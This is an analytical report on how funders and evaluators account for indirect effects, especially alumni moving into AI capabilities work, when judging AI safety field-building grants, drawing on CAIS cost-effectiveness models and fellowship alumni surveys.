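# Accounting for indirect effects when evaluating AI safety field-building grants

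## AI safety field-building grants and their indirect effects

Field-building in AI safety means bringing people into the field or equipping them to work in it. Philanthropic funders pay for training courses, fellowships, student groups and events because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that too few people are working to prevent one. They hope participants will go on to do safety work, meaning research, policy or support work that aims to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Capabilities work, by contrast, makes AI systems more powerful. The standard example is work on pretraining, the main stage of building a new model, at a company that trains the most capable models (a frontier lab).

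The indirect effects of a field-building grant are its consequences outside its stated aim. Some are good; for example, a course for researchers may leave a few civil servants better informed. Most of those people argue about are bad, such as graduates of a safety programme taking capabilities jobs, or a lab looking more responsible than it is because it has hired safety staff. An evaluator is anyone who judges what a grant is worth, whether a funder's employee, a part-time fund manager, an outside reviewer or the programme itself. Every evaluator handles indirect effects in some way, even if only by leaving them out.

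### What the money pays for

Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), the largest funder of AI safety work, calls field-building "capacity-building". Its open call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers projects that help newcomers enter the field, support people already in it, or contribute to public discussion of what AI may do.

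Courses are the cheapest way to enter the field. BlueDot Impact teaches AI safety online, and ML4Good runs in-person bootcamps around the world. Mentored research fellowships take fewer people and require more of them. MATS, a leading fellowship, brings early-career researchers to Berkeley to work under established ones. Student groups, such as the one at Harvard, run reading groups and retreats. Funders also pay for workshops, career advice, videos, podcasts, and shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. Much of the benefit of these offices comes from which people sit near each other.

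Fellowships have become a large part of AI safety field-building. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports an estimate by two field-building organisations that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026, along with about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. The same guide estimates that the whole field had a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, so the 2026 fellows may outnumber the 2025 workforce. What fellows learn depends heavily on who mentors them. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, compared the projects offered by four programmes and described each project as the mentor's bet on which research will matter.

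### From grant to safety work

Field-building grants are meant to fund programmes that train people, who then get jobs and do safety work. Marius Hobbhahn's career followed this route almost exactly. In 2022 a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let Hobbhahn start safety research alongside a doctorate. Hobbhahn took part in MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Hobbhahn told Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes this quote in a set of testimonials that Bergal admits to cherry-picking.

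The general argument is that spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of safety work is usually better than spending that time on the work yourself. That holds only if persuasion works. Bergal's main evidence that it does is a 2023 survey in which 329 people who were already doing valuable work on catastrophic risks, or were likely to, listed the four biggest influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came up most often, at 25%.

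Bergal flags the obvious problems: the team found respondents partly through the organisations it was asking about, and respondents knew which funder was running the survey. A more important limit for indirect effects is that the survey went to people who had stayed in the field or were heading into it. A funder can learn from it what drew those people in, but almost nothing about people who went through the same programmes and ended up elsewhere.

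The estimate of BlueDot's impact has a similar gap. According to 80,000 Hours, over 7,000 people have taken part in BlueDot's courses, and close to 1,000 of them now work full-time on safety. Most of those might have entered the field anyway, so 80,000 Hours assumes, for illustration, that BlueDot made each of them only about 10% more likely to do so. On that modest assumption, BlueDot's staff of seven gets credit for roughly 100 careers. But the estimate leaves out the other 6,000 or so people, including any who learned about AI on the course and went on to build it.

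### The funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving is far bigger than the other funders. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In March 2026, Bergal reported that its capacity-building team had 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, and had given over $150 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives newer figures for a wider portfolio that combines technical safety, security and field-building: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion planned for 2026, of which $352 million went out in August.

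The two figures for 2025 imply that around two-fifths of the billion, or more than $400 million, will go to field-building this year. That is probably too high, since Bergal's team also funds some work outside AI and the largest new grant, $160 million, went to a research organisation. Even if the share is lower, each grantmaker is awarding a lot of money, and doing so faster than before. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from just one person besides its investigator. Indirect effects take time to trace, so an evaluator working at that pace will mostly rely on views formed earlier.

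The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a much smaller scale. It was part of EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement devoted to doing good as effectively as possible. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average. Its managers closed it in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that other funders now make the kinds of grant that few made in 2017, and that the managers, most of whom had other jobs in the field, saw better uses for their time. It also cites friction with the Centre. Some of the grants that most excited the fund's head carried legal or reputational risk for the Centre, and over the years this narrowed what the head was willing to consider.

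About $2.8 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining balance goes to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million goes to seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor has a new full-time team, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page describes early-stage grants of typically $10,000 to $150,000. It prioritizes technical safety and governance, with field-building in a supporting role. Donors cannot rely on the old fund's record to judge the new one. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can declined to apply its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund to a fund with a different team and scope.

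Some of the former managers continue part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants. The platform expected to pay out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and has since decided those grants. Several funders have people in common. The Long-Term Future Fund's chair once also worked at Open Philanthropy, an overlap that *EA Funds organisational update* set out to reduce. Because of such overlap, agreement between two funders about a project may be worth less than two independent opinions.

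The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Each of its evaluators draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator, and software turns the curves into grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations, of which *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes about 86% to AI. MATS received $289,000 and AI Safety Camp $200,000. One panel of evaluators recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships, and another recommended $1,002,000. Part of that gap may be coordination, since evaluators discuss applications as they go, but informed people can also differ widely about one field-building project. An evaluator who worries about side effects can lower an applicant's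 curve, but readers of the published table can't tell when this has happened.

The fund planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, according to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest whose numbers are often its compiler's best guesses. The bulletin also forecasts about $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Both figures are for AI safety as a whole.

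Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic did so in November. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth already depends on AI. If so, the people deciding whether sending talent to the labs is harmful have budgets that rise and fall with the labs' value. Their judgement may still be right, but this is a reason to want their reasoning in writing.

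### The accounting

The worth of a grant is a sum:

**Net value = intended benefit + indirect effects − cost**

or, writing the indirect effects out separately,

V = B + (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ) − C.

B is the added safety work. Each E is one indirect effect, positive or negative. C is the good the same money would have done in its next best use. All the terms must be in the same unit before they can be added, and the Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness models use the quality-adjusted research year (QARY).

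B and every E are differences between the world with the grant and the counterfactual world without it. Suppose a fellow finishes a programme and joins a pretraining team. If she would have joined that team anyway, the grant's effect through her is roughly nil, even though she appears in the alumni statistics as a capabilities hire. If she would otherwise have worked at a bank, the grant did change her career, but the lab would probably have filled the post with somebody else. The lab then gains the difference between her contribution and that person's, and that person is free to do something else.

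The same discounts apply to participants who take safety jobs as to those who take capabilities jobs. If an evaluator writes off the capabilities hires as people who would have gone regardless, but credits the programme in full for every safety hire, nearly every programme will look good.

If another funder would have paid for the same fellowship, the grant's counterfactual effect is whatever that funder does with the money it saved.

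### Four ways to treat an effect

Evaluators can estimate indirect effects numerically. Commenters on Bergal's post did this by comparing the number of MATS alumni in safety jobs with the number in capabilities jobs and arguing about what ratio of the two would cancel out.

More often, evaluators weigh indirect harm by judgement. Bergal lists ways capacity-building can do harm, including misrepresenting key ideas, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, and empowering individuals who make the field worse. Bergal's best guess is that the benefits have been much larger, even after counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster who was a major donor to the same community. 80,000 Hours considers a similar list and reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones. Both are informed opinions from people who want more field-building,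 and neither includes a figure that a critic could check.

An evaluator can also treat an indirect effect as a reason to reject a project, turning it down past some level of risk without weighing the harm against the benefit. The Long-Term Future Fund's trouble with its host came close to this, since legal and reputational risk shaped which grants the fund's head would consider at all.

Last, evaluators can ignore an effect. In the formula, this is the same as setting its E to zero, a strong claim that they may not intend to make. Some defend ignoring effects by appealing to cluelessness, the idea that we have no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences are good or bad. Readers can't easily tell whether evaluators ignored an effect or considered it and found it small, because the write-up omits it in either case.

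One evaluator may use all four on a single grant.

### A fellowship of 100 people

Suppose one grant funds a three-month fellowship for 100 people. It pays for their stipends, desks in a shared office, and mentors from universities, nonprofits and frontier labs. A year later, the organisers write to their alumni. The result they most want to report, which belongs under B, is the number of fellows now in safety jobs minus those who would have got there without the fellowship.

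Some of the fellowship's other alumni do capabilities work at frontier labs, and a few have jobs that are hard to classify. The evaluator needs to know how many there are, and then to estimate the harm ratio, which is the harm done by one added capabilities researcher divided by the good done by one added safety researcher. Two more alumni, who met in the shared office, have started an AI company. It will probably stay small, but if it grew into a frontier lab, its effects could outweigh everything else the fellowship did, for better or worse.

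Several fellows took safety jobs inside the labs. Their research counts under B, but the labs also benefit from employing them, because recruits and regulators see a serious safety team. Critics call this safety-washing when it makes dangerous development look responsible.

Meanwhile, the community has grown by 100 people. The newcomers bring skills it lacked, and they share less of its background. Their mentors gave up research time to supervise them, and some fellows are still applying for jobs, of which there are too few. All of them were doing something else before, including one who worked in public health and four who have left doctorates. A commenter on Bergal's post objected to this effect, having met dozens of people in other good causes who seemed to feel pressure to move into AI regardless of their experience.

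Then suppose a newspaper reports that the fellowship's director covered up misconduct. Applications fall at other programmes that had nothing to do with it, and a university closes its student group.

Three funders had rejected the proposal before a fourth paid for it, because each thought it might do more harm than good. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several funders can launch a project alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens, so harmful projects go ahead more often than they would if the funders pooled their judgement.

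## What published cost-effectiveness models count

Few evaluators have published a numerical model of what field-building achieves. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does safety research and runs its own field-building programmes, released models of seven programmes, along with the code, in July 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four student programmes, and a companion analysis covers three for professionals. The modellers had to express every assumption as a number, so readers can check which indirect effects they counted.

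### The quality-adjusted research year

A QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist who has average ability for a machine-learning researcher and is at peak productivity. The scientist does the work now, on a topic as useful for safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Any other year of research is worth more or less than one QARY, depending on how it differs from this standard.

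To value one participant, the modellers add up a whole career, from the start of the programme until 60 years later:

**QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · q(t) dt**

- s is scientist-equivalence, the value of an hour of this person's kind of work relative to an hour of a research scientist's. A professor counts as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1.
- a is ability, relative to the average machine-learning researcher.
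- h is research labour, the share of a full working year that goes into research.
- r is relevance, the value of the topic for safety relative to adversarial robustness. Work on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) counts as 10, and work on keeping AI systems from seeking power as 100. Research that the Center thinks has little to do with safety counts as 0.
- p is productivity relative to the person's peak. Halfway through a doctorate it is about 0.5.
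- d is the time discount. Research loses 20% of its value for each year that it lies in the future.
- q is the probability that the person still works in AI.

The modellers do this calculation twice, once with the programme and once without it, and the difference is the programme's benefit. The code therefore has two sets of inputs for each programme. In an example from *Parameters*, the guide to those inputs, an undergraduate's later research has a relevance of 2 with the programme and 1 without it. A programme's score is its benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

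In the notation of V = B + E₁ + … + Eₙ − C, QARYs measure B.

### Ten undergraduates and $200,000

The simplest published example is an imaginary $200,000 programme for 10 undergraduates. They graduate in two years, and from then until year 60 each has a 2% chance of being a research scientist. Everyone has average ability, works on adversarial robustness at full productivity and never leaves AI, and there is no discount. Over those 58 years, each participant produces

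0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs.

Without the programme, the same people would research something of little relevance to safety. That has a relevance of 0, so their whole careers are worth 0 QARYs. The programme gets credit for 10 × (1.16 − 0) = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. (It is a coincidence that this matches the number of years.)

At a discount rate of 20% a year, 58 years of research starting two years from now are worth about as much as 2.9 years of research today. The discount alone lowers the programme's score from 58 to about 2.9 per $1 million.

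### The results

For real programmes, the modellers replaced these round numbers with estimates of how many participants become researchers, in which roles and on which topics.

| Programme | Cost | Benefit (QARYs) | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
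| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: one scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme for selected high-school students. Its low score reflects its cost and how long its participants would take to start doing research. The models count only technical safety research, so the score doesn't cover Atlas's broader aims. ML Safety Scholars was the Center's own summer course for undergraduates, which the Center had already dropped. The student group is a composite of expensive, intensive groups at top universities. The last three rows are a prize contest, a workshop and a social event, all at leading machine-learning conferences.

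The baselines are hypothetical grants that pay one very able person to work on trojans instead of something irrelevant to safety, which would produce no QARYs. This scientist is estimated to produce 84 QARYs in a year, which puzzled some readers. The modellers assume that the scientist is 10 times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 QARYs. Small reductions for time and productivity bring the total down to 84.

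One reader looked for that tenfold ability in the code and reported that every ability variable in the parameter files equalled one, as did the average that the code printed. Nobody has replied to the comment. The published 84 must include the factor of 10, because without it the answer would be 8.4. Either the code sets ability somewhere else, or the public version differs from the one behind the published results. Setting ability to one would cut the scientist's score from 170 to 17, which matters a lot for the comparison with direct funding. It would make little difference for most student participants, whose average ability is between 0.9 and 1.1 in the write-up, though PhD students in the student group get 1.5.

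### What drives the numbers

The student analysis adds its assumptions in stages, so readers can see how much each contributes. The scores below are in QARYs per $1 million.

| Programme | Cost and number of participants | Adding career odds and roles | Adding ability and relevance | Adding productivity, staying in AI and the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
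| ML Safety Scholars | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

Relevance accounts for most of the jump in the third column of scores. Its effect depends only on how likely a participant is to change topic and how much better the new topic is. A 10% chance of moving from a topic worth 0 to one worth 100 has the same value as a 1% chance of moving from a topic worth 0 to one worth 1,000. Researchers disagree by orders of magnitude about how much different topics matter, and the modellers accept that two plausible views could produce results that differ by a factor of 1,000.

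To estimate the relevance figures, the modellers asked people who had worked on the programmes which topics participants would pursue with and without the programmes, then applied the Center's own weights to those topics. In the professional analysis, they say this method is not robust and recommend comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. They describe most of their assumptions overall as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought".

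The NeurIPS social had about 310 attendees, a very rough count of everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The model estimates that it produced 150 QARYs, or about half a research year per attendee. The assumed change in each person's research is small, but it lasts for years, and many attendees were professors, who count as 10 scientists each. The social cost only about $15 per head. The resulting estimate of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million may be correct, but nobody measured whether the attendees changed what they worked on. A funder also could not spend $1 million on socials at that rate, and the modellers warn that socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes.

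The last column is lower mainly because of the discount. Scores fall about 70-fold for Atlas, 50-fold for the summer course and the stipends, and 20-fold for the student group, where some members are already doing doctorates. The modellers discount later research because new research fields tend to grow exponentially at first, and someone who joins a field of three people can shape it more than someone who joins a field of 300. They would also accept a discount rate of 30%. Others think the best safety research needs more advanced AI models than exist today, which would make later research more valuable.

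This disagreement has large consequences. An undergraduate halfway through a degree would finish a doctorate in about eight years. At the 20% discount, a year of research today is worth as much as six years of research done then. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, a year of research today is worth less than a quarter as much as a year of research done then. Evaluators who expect powerful AI soon should discount more steeply, and many people in the field now expect it within a few years. On that view, programmes for schoolchildren do even worse than the table suggests.

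### Everything that counts as zero

In the worked example, the research the undergraduates would otherwise have done has a relevance of 0, so the result is the same whether they would have worked on medical imaging or on pretraining the next frontier model. The table applies the same rule to people like the alumni of the 100-person fellowship.

| Without the programme | With the programme | Credit in QARYs |
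|---|---|---|
| Works at a bank | Does safety research | Positive |
| Works on pretraining | Does the same safety research | Positive, by the same amount |
| Works at a bank | Works on pretraining | 0 |
| Works in public health | Looks for a safety job and finds none | 0 |
| Does safety research | Works on pretraining | Negative, by the safety research lost |

The last row means that a programme can score below zero only by reducing the amount of safety research. The score doesn't fall if the programme makes AI more capable or if participants give up useful careers in other fields. The student model also accounts for some participants moving to less relevant topics after their doctorates. From then on they earn less credit, or none, whatever they build.

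The second row shows that the models can also undercount good effects. A programme that persuades someone to leave a pretraining team gets no more credit than one that recruits a banker. If capabilities work is harmful, the first programme deserves extra credit for stopping some of it.

None of the relevance weights in the Center's write-ups is negative, though the formula allows negative weights. An evaluator who thinks capabilities work is harmful could give it a negative weight, which would amount to choosing a harm ratio. The code's guide suggests that people with different views use separate sets of inputs, and the Center for AI Safety's *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models* has a tab for the most contentious definitions.

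The modellers acknowledge that they leave out interactions between programmes, threshold effects and diffuse effects. Interactions matter because the same student might attend Atlas, join a university group and then receive a stipend, so the separate models could each count much of the same career. Most of the indirect effects in dispute are diffuse. If a lab gains credibility by hiring a programme's graduates, or a scandal at one fellowship puts people off others, no individual participant's research changes in a way that the integral would capture.

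Work outside research has no value in QARYs either. A programme would get no credit for what its trainees later did as ministers, lobbyists or generals. The Center calls this narrow focus on research the unit's most important limitation, and suggests setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. Evaluators could also set a rate for harms.

Accounting for side effects might not change a decision. The Center mostly wanted to compare programmes, and their ranking would stay the same if side effects reduced every programme's benefit by the same percentage. A correction of 20% or 30% also looks like false precision when views about relevance can change a result a thousandfold.

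Side effects probably don't cancel the same share of every program's benefit. A group for computer-science students at a top university is likely to send more people to frontier labs, for better or worse, than a short course for 16-year-olds. The comparison with direct funding is even more sensitive to side effects, because paying an established scientist to switch topics recruits nobody new. Undergraduate stipends score 340 and the scientist scores 170, so side effects that cancelled half of the stipends' benefit would make the two equal.

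Even if the relevance weights are a thousand times too high, the programme still does a little good, though it has wasted its budget. But if the model leaves out a harm, the true total could be negative, and spending more would then make things worse.

### After 2023

The Center for AI Safety said in 2023 that the models had helped it evaluate programmes, but there is little sign that it still uses them. A reader asked whether the results had changed its choice of programmes and whether it still relied on the approach, but got no reply. Its public code, *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, has three recorded changes and no formal releases. The scores are best read as a record of one organisation's views in 2023, and are a poor guide to what a fellowship or student group achieves now.

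Funders make rough cost-effectiveness calculations but seldom publish them for field-building. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) explained that its staff adapt these calculations to the kind of grant. They might estimate the years of healthy life saved by a health grant, or how much money a movement-building organisation could raise for highly cost-effective charities. Some calculations are based on a grantee's record and others on its plans. The movement-building estimate has the same gap as the QARY because it measures only the grant's intended benefit.

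In January 2024 Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research published an assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small teams to work on a research project with a mentor. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, which discloses that Arb's directors had attended the camp. It measures the cost of producing one safety researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, which is a simpler unit than the QARY.

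For the assessment, researchers at Arb looked up 101 people who had attended three earlier camps and found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety afterwards but not before. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or related fields left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers had plausibly turned towards safety because of the camp. The researchers also surveyed past participants, and 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate among all participants is only 1.6%.

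Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants become new researchers. The organisers proposed to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year on roughly 100 participants, so each new researcher would cost $6,000 to $60,000. The assessment's headline range is $12,000 to $30,000. For comparison, it gives $53,000 as the average for a year's training grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

Commenters tried to convert this into QARYs. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of research, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1 million, about the same as undergraduate stipends. But the Center's discount reduces the ten years to about four and a half, and perhaps only half of the recruits become scientists, while the rest take jobs that count for much less. That leaves about 75 QARYs per $1 million. If the recruits also take three years to get started, the figure halves again. The camp could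 look better or worse than a university student group, depending on assumptions that have little to do with the camp.

Holton and Yagudin also assume that more safety research is good, though they note this could be false if the research also increases risk. They further assume that the camp has no negative effects on its participants or on the field. Their model has no term for harm, and the 90 or more participants out of every 100 who do not become new safety researchers do not affect the total.

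Counting publications on "AI or AI safety" has a similar problem. A participant who went on to publish research that made models more capable would have counted as one of the 21 possible successes. The narrower count of 8 should exclude such people, but it doesn't show how many there were. Arb had already looked up 101 careers, so it could have sorted them by the kind of AI work each person went on to do. The assessment leaves it to further research to explain why some participants never moved into safety.

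## How many alumni go on to capabilities work

MATS has published more than most programmes about where its alumni go. Its first figure for capabilities work, from 2024, was 1.4% of survey respondents. Figures its co-executive director gave in 2026 imply about 10%. Some of that rise may be real, since people change jobs, but the first figure was also too low when MATS published it.

### The 2024 survey

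In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (making AI systems do what people intend, or containing them if they don't), and 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities", and about a fifth chose something else.

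MATS also listed how alumni who chose "capabilities" described their work. The list originally had five entries, but an erratum removed two people who hadn't completed the programme in the period covered. Of the remaining three, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, one did "alignment and pretraining" there, and one was at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to boost AI safety.

According to the same erratum, two of the three first answered in September 2024, so they appear in the list but were too late to be counted in the 1.4%. The published percentage therefore leaves out at least one of the two people doing pretraining.

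If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all. Three of them, or 1.9%, are known to have labeled their own work as capabilities. This is the lowest the share could be by the alumni's own labels, since it assumes that nobody who didn't reply was working on capabilities.

### The people who did not reply

About 85 alumni are missing from the statistics. If a fraction x of them did capabilities work, the share among all alumni was

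(1 + 85x) / 157.

| Share of the missing alumni in capabilities | Share of all alumni in capabilities |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 1.4% (same as respondents) | 1.4% |
| 5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 11% |

The two late answers rule out the first two rows. Nothing in the survey rules out the last.

The missing alumni may differ from the rest, since someone who has joined a pretraining team may not want to tell a safety programme about it, or may have stopped reading its emails. But a safety researcher with a deadline may also ignore a survey, and some of the 85 have probably left AI altogether.

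Survey researchers sometimes treat late respondents as a rough guide to people who never respond. Here, two late respondents chose capabilities, compared with one of the 72 who answered on time. We can't calculate a rate for late respondents without knowing how many there were. Two would be 20% of ten late respondents but 5% of forty.

### Eight to one

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, gave very different figures in the 2026 discussion of Bergal's case for capacity-building. Kidd wrote that MATS's longitudinal career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities. In the 2024 survey the ratio was 56 to 1, counting independent researchers as working in safety.

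Kidd gave no headcounts, dates or definitions with the new ratio, and MATS does not seem to have published the data behind it. A January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, allows a rough estimate of the headcounts. Kidd said that 80% of MATS's 446 alumni had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, though some of these were independent researchers living on grants. If eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, then 10% of alumni, or about 45 people, work in capabilities. Kidd also said 98% had some kind of employment, so roughly another 8% would have jobs in neither field.

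The headcount is less certain than the percentage. On the podcast and in MATS's announcement of its summer 2026 programme, the 80% applies to alumni in general, but a version of the announcement that MATS sent to a mailing list for language researchers limits it to people who graduated before 2025. If the eight-to-one ratio has the same limit, it covers fewer than 446 people, and the headcount of 45 is too high.

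Still, Kidd's ratio deserves more weight than the 1.4%, because Kidd can see MATS's internal records and has good reason to prefer a smaller number. Kidd also thinks the programme does far more good than harm at a ratio of eight to one, but that depends on how much good or harm each role does.

### A survey with impossible categories

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people replied. The results are in *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026), a set of 31 analyses meant to help design selection for the autumn 2026 programme. It lists no author or publisher, but it draws on MATS's applications and mentor evaluations, so it presumably comes from MATS or someone working with its records.

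The analysis tabulates outcomes for 106 of the respondents by cohort. It lists between 83% and 100% of each cohort as working at an AI safety organisation, and between 50% and 100% as working at a frontier lab. Across all cohorts, that is about 101 people at safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 of the 106 must be counted in both groups.

Some overlap makes sense, because a person on a lab's safety team could reasonably count as both. But it is hard to believe that four-fifths of respondents work at frontier labs. The table is also inconsistent with the commentary under it, which gives the share at safety nonprofits and companies as "50–80%+" when the lowest figure in the table is 83%. According to the commentary, alumni credited connections and credentials more often than skills, but the accompanying count puts research and technical skill first. A coding error seems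 likely. The frontier-lab column is not evidence that MATS mostly supplies staff to the labs, and the table has no column for capabilities work anyway.

According to the analysis, the survey is opt-in and skews towards engaged and successful alumni, so its results should be treated as an upper bound on MATS's impact. But a survey that overstates how many alumni went into safety probably understates how many went into capabilities, which could lead an evaluator to underestimate harm.

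### Nine fellowships on LinkedIn

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, which avoided relying on their replies. The largest group, 218, came from MATS. Clay's preliminary estimate was that around 80% were working in AI safety. This surprised several commenters, and Clay told one of them that the jobs had been classified by eye, without a formal definition of safety work.

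Another commenter asked how many were at frontier labs and in which roles. Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, leaving out anyone explicitly on a safety team.

Those 30 aren't all capabilities researchers. Labs employ lawyers, policy staff and security engineers too, and Clay had not broken the number down by role. The estimate also misses anyone doing capabilities work at a company that isn't a frontier lab.

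An evaluator of a technical fellowship should expect a higher share of alumni to go on to capabilities work than the average across Clay's nine fellowships. The nine include Tarbell, which places journalists, and Talos, which places people in policy jobs, and few of their fellows could join a pretraining team. The 30 people probably didn't all come from MATS, but if they had, they would be 14% of its profiles.

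The LinkedIn data also has a selection problem, because Clay estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. The rest don't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship. Counting them as working in safety would raise the 80% figure, even though they hadn't yet chosen what to do next.

| Source | Who is covered | Safety | Capabilities, or the nearest category | Ratio |
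|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | 78% | 1.4% | 56 to 1 |
| Clay | 647 profiles, nine fellowships | about 80% | 4.5% at frontier labs, outside safety teams | about 18 to 1 |
| Kidd, 2026 | MATS alumni, number not given | about 80% | about 10%, implied | 8 to 1 |

The safety share is nearly the same in every row, but the capabilities share varies sevenfold. So even if a programme accurately reports that four-fifths of its alumni work in safety, readers can infer almost nothing about how many work on capabilities. For a technical fellowship like MATS, the evidence is consistent with a capabilities share of 2% to 12%, and Kidd's ratio suggests the upper part of that range.

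### What other programmes report

In late 2026, BlueDot reported on its website that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of a course. According to 80,000 Hours' figures, only about 14% of BlueDot's alumni have full-time safety roles, so either the 25% includes jobs other than full-time safety work or recent graduates have done better than earlier ones. BlueDot also advertises that hiring managers at all the major AI companies recruit from its community, but doesn't specify what work the companies hire them to do.

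ARENA, which runs a course in London on machine-learning engineering for safety work, gave more detail about the 26 people who finished in June 2026. Six had arranged full-time safety jobs before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process for a safety role, eight were applying, five planned to apply later, and one was going into work on AI safety and biosecurity.

None of these categories is capabilities work. But participants answered on the last day of five weeks in an office full of safety researchers, and most were describing intentions. ARENA acknowledges that the skills it teaches also apply to general AI development. For example, participants' average confidence that they could implement RLHF (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), given some of the code, rose from 4.6 to 8.5 out of 10, and that skill is useful to any lab with a chatbot. ARENA tries to manage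 the risk by selecting people likely to pursue safety over general AI development and by advertising mostly through safety channels. We won't know whether this works until someone finds out what the 26 are doing in 2028 or 2029.

An older result from MATS shows why early counts can mislead. In December 2024, MATS followed up its spring 2024 extension fellows, who had stayed on after the main programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on safety, 6% were building skills in industry outside safety, and 17% had not found work. Most had been aiming for a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. A capabilities count then would have been close to zero because almost nobody had reached the labs yet.

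### What counts as a capabilities job

Even if every alumnus replied, the evaluator would still have to classify the answers. Small choices about what counts as capabilities work matter because so few alumni are in that category.

One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to take a safety job at Anthropic, studying models deliberately trained to misbehave. The job title was "Member of Technical Staff", which labs also give to people who do pretraining, and a LinkedIn profile might show only the employer and the title. Clay's method would count this person among the 30 unless the profile named the team. Sorting alumni by employer makes every lab hire look like a loss to safety, but using team names instead means relying on how the lab labels its own work.

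The alumnus doing "alignment and pretraining" classed the work as capabilities, but someone else with that job could as easily have chosen alignment. The published 1.4% is a single person, so one such choice could double it or reduce it to zero. The alumnus at the incubator also seems to have chosen capabilities, even though the stated purpose of the work was safety.

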